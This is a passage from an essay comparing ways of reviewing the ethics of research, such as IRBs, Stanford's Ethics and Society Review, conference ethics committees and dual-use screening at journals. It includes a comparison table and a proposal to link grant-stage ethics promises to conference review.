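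A separate university committee avoids much of this. The federal rule applies to IRBs, so a university can set up another body to discuss long-range effects, as Stanford did. Since 2013, Microsoft has run a review of its own research that considers effects on communities as well as individuals. A separate body can advise on distant harm while the IRB keeps its veto for harm to participants. But it has to explain the difference. In Stanford's first year, 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters that belonged to the IRB, such as the safety of study participants.

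Any review done before a study also has to rely on the researchers' plan. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval has become a formality for some researchers, who stop thinking about ethics once they have it. They want boards to review studies afterwards as well. Stanford planned to ask for yearly updates, which would at least show whether a project had changed.

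### The options compared

| Check | Timing | Who judges | Power | Research it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics review at AI conferences | After the work | Ethics reviewers, once a technical reviewer raises a flag | Advice; program chairs can reject | Flagged papers |
| Ethics and Society Review | Before the grant | Academics from several disciplines | Can delay a grant or advise against it | Proposals that a participating funder wants to support |
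| Security conferences' ethics committees | After the work | Security researchers, with philosophers at USENIX Security | Advice; program chairs can reject | Flagged papers |
| Compulsory ethics section | While authors write the paper | The authors, then every reviewer | Rejection if the section is missing | All papers sent to the conference |
| Early ethics submission (proposed) | Before data collection | Reviewers chosen by the conference | Could bar the later paper | Studies meant for that conference |
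| Dual-use screening at journals | After the work | Editors and biosecurity specialists | Can demand cuts or refuse the paper | Papers that worry an editor |
| IRB under present US rules | Before the study | Scientists and others appointed by the institution | Can stop or change the study | Research on human subjects |
| IRB with a wider remit (proposed) | Before the study | The same board, with added specialists | Could stop or change the study | Potentially all research at the institution |

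A company that pays for its own research and publishes nothing can avoid nearly all of these checks. An IRB may still review the work if the company collaborates with a university or takes part in a federally funded study.

For academic research, the early and late checks would work better if they shared information. A Stanford panel gets researchers to make promises but doesn't read the resulting papers, and the conference reviewers who do read them don't know what was promised. A funder could require grant holders to attach their ethics statement and the agreed changes to every submission. A technical reviewer could then see that the tutoring team had promised to test its system on a range of students, and look for the results. This would take a few minutes and require no training in ethics. It would also give researchers a reason to keep their promises after receiving the money.
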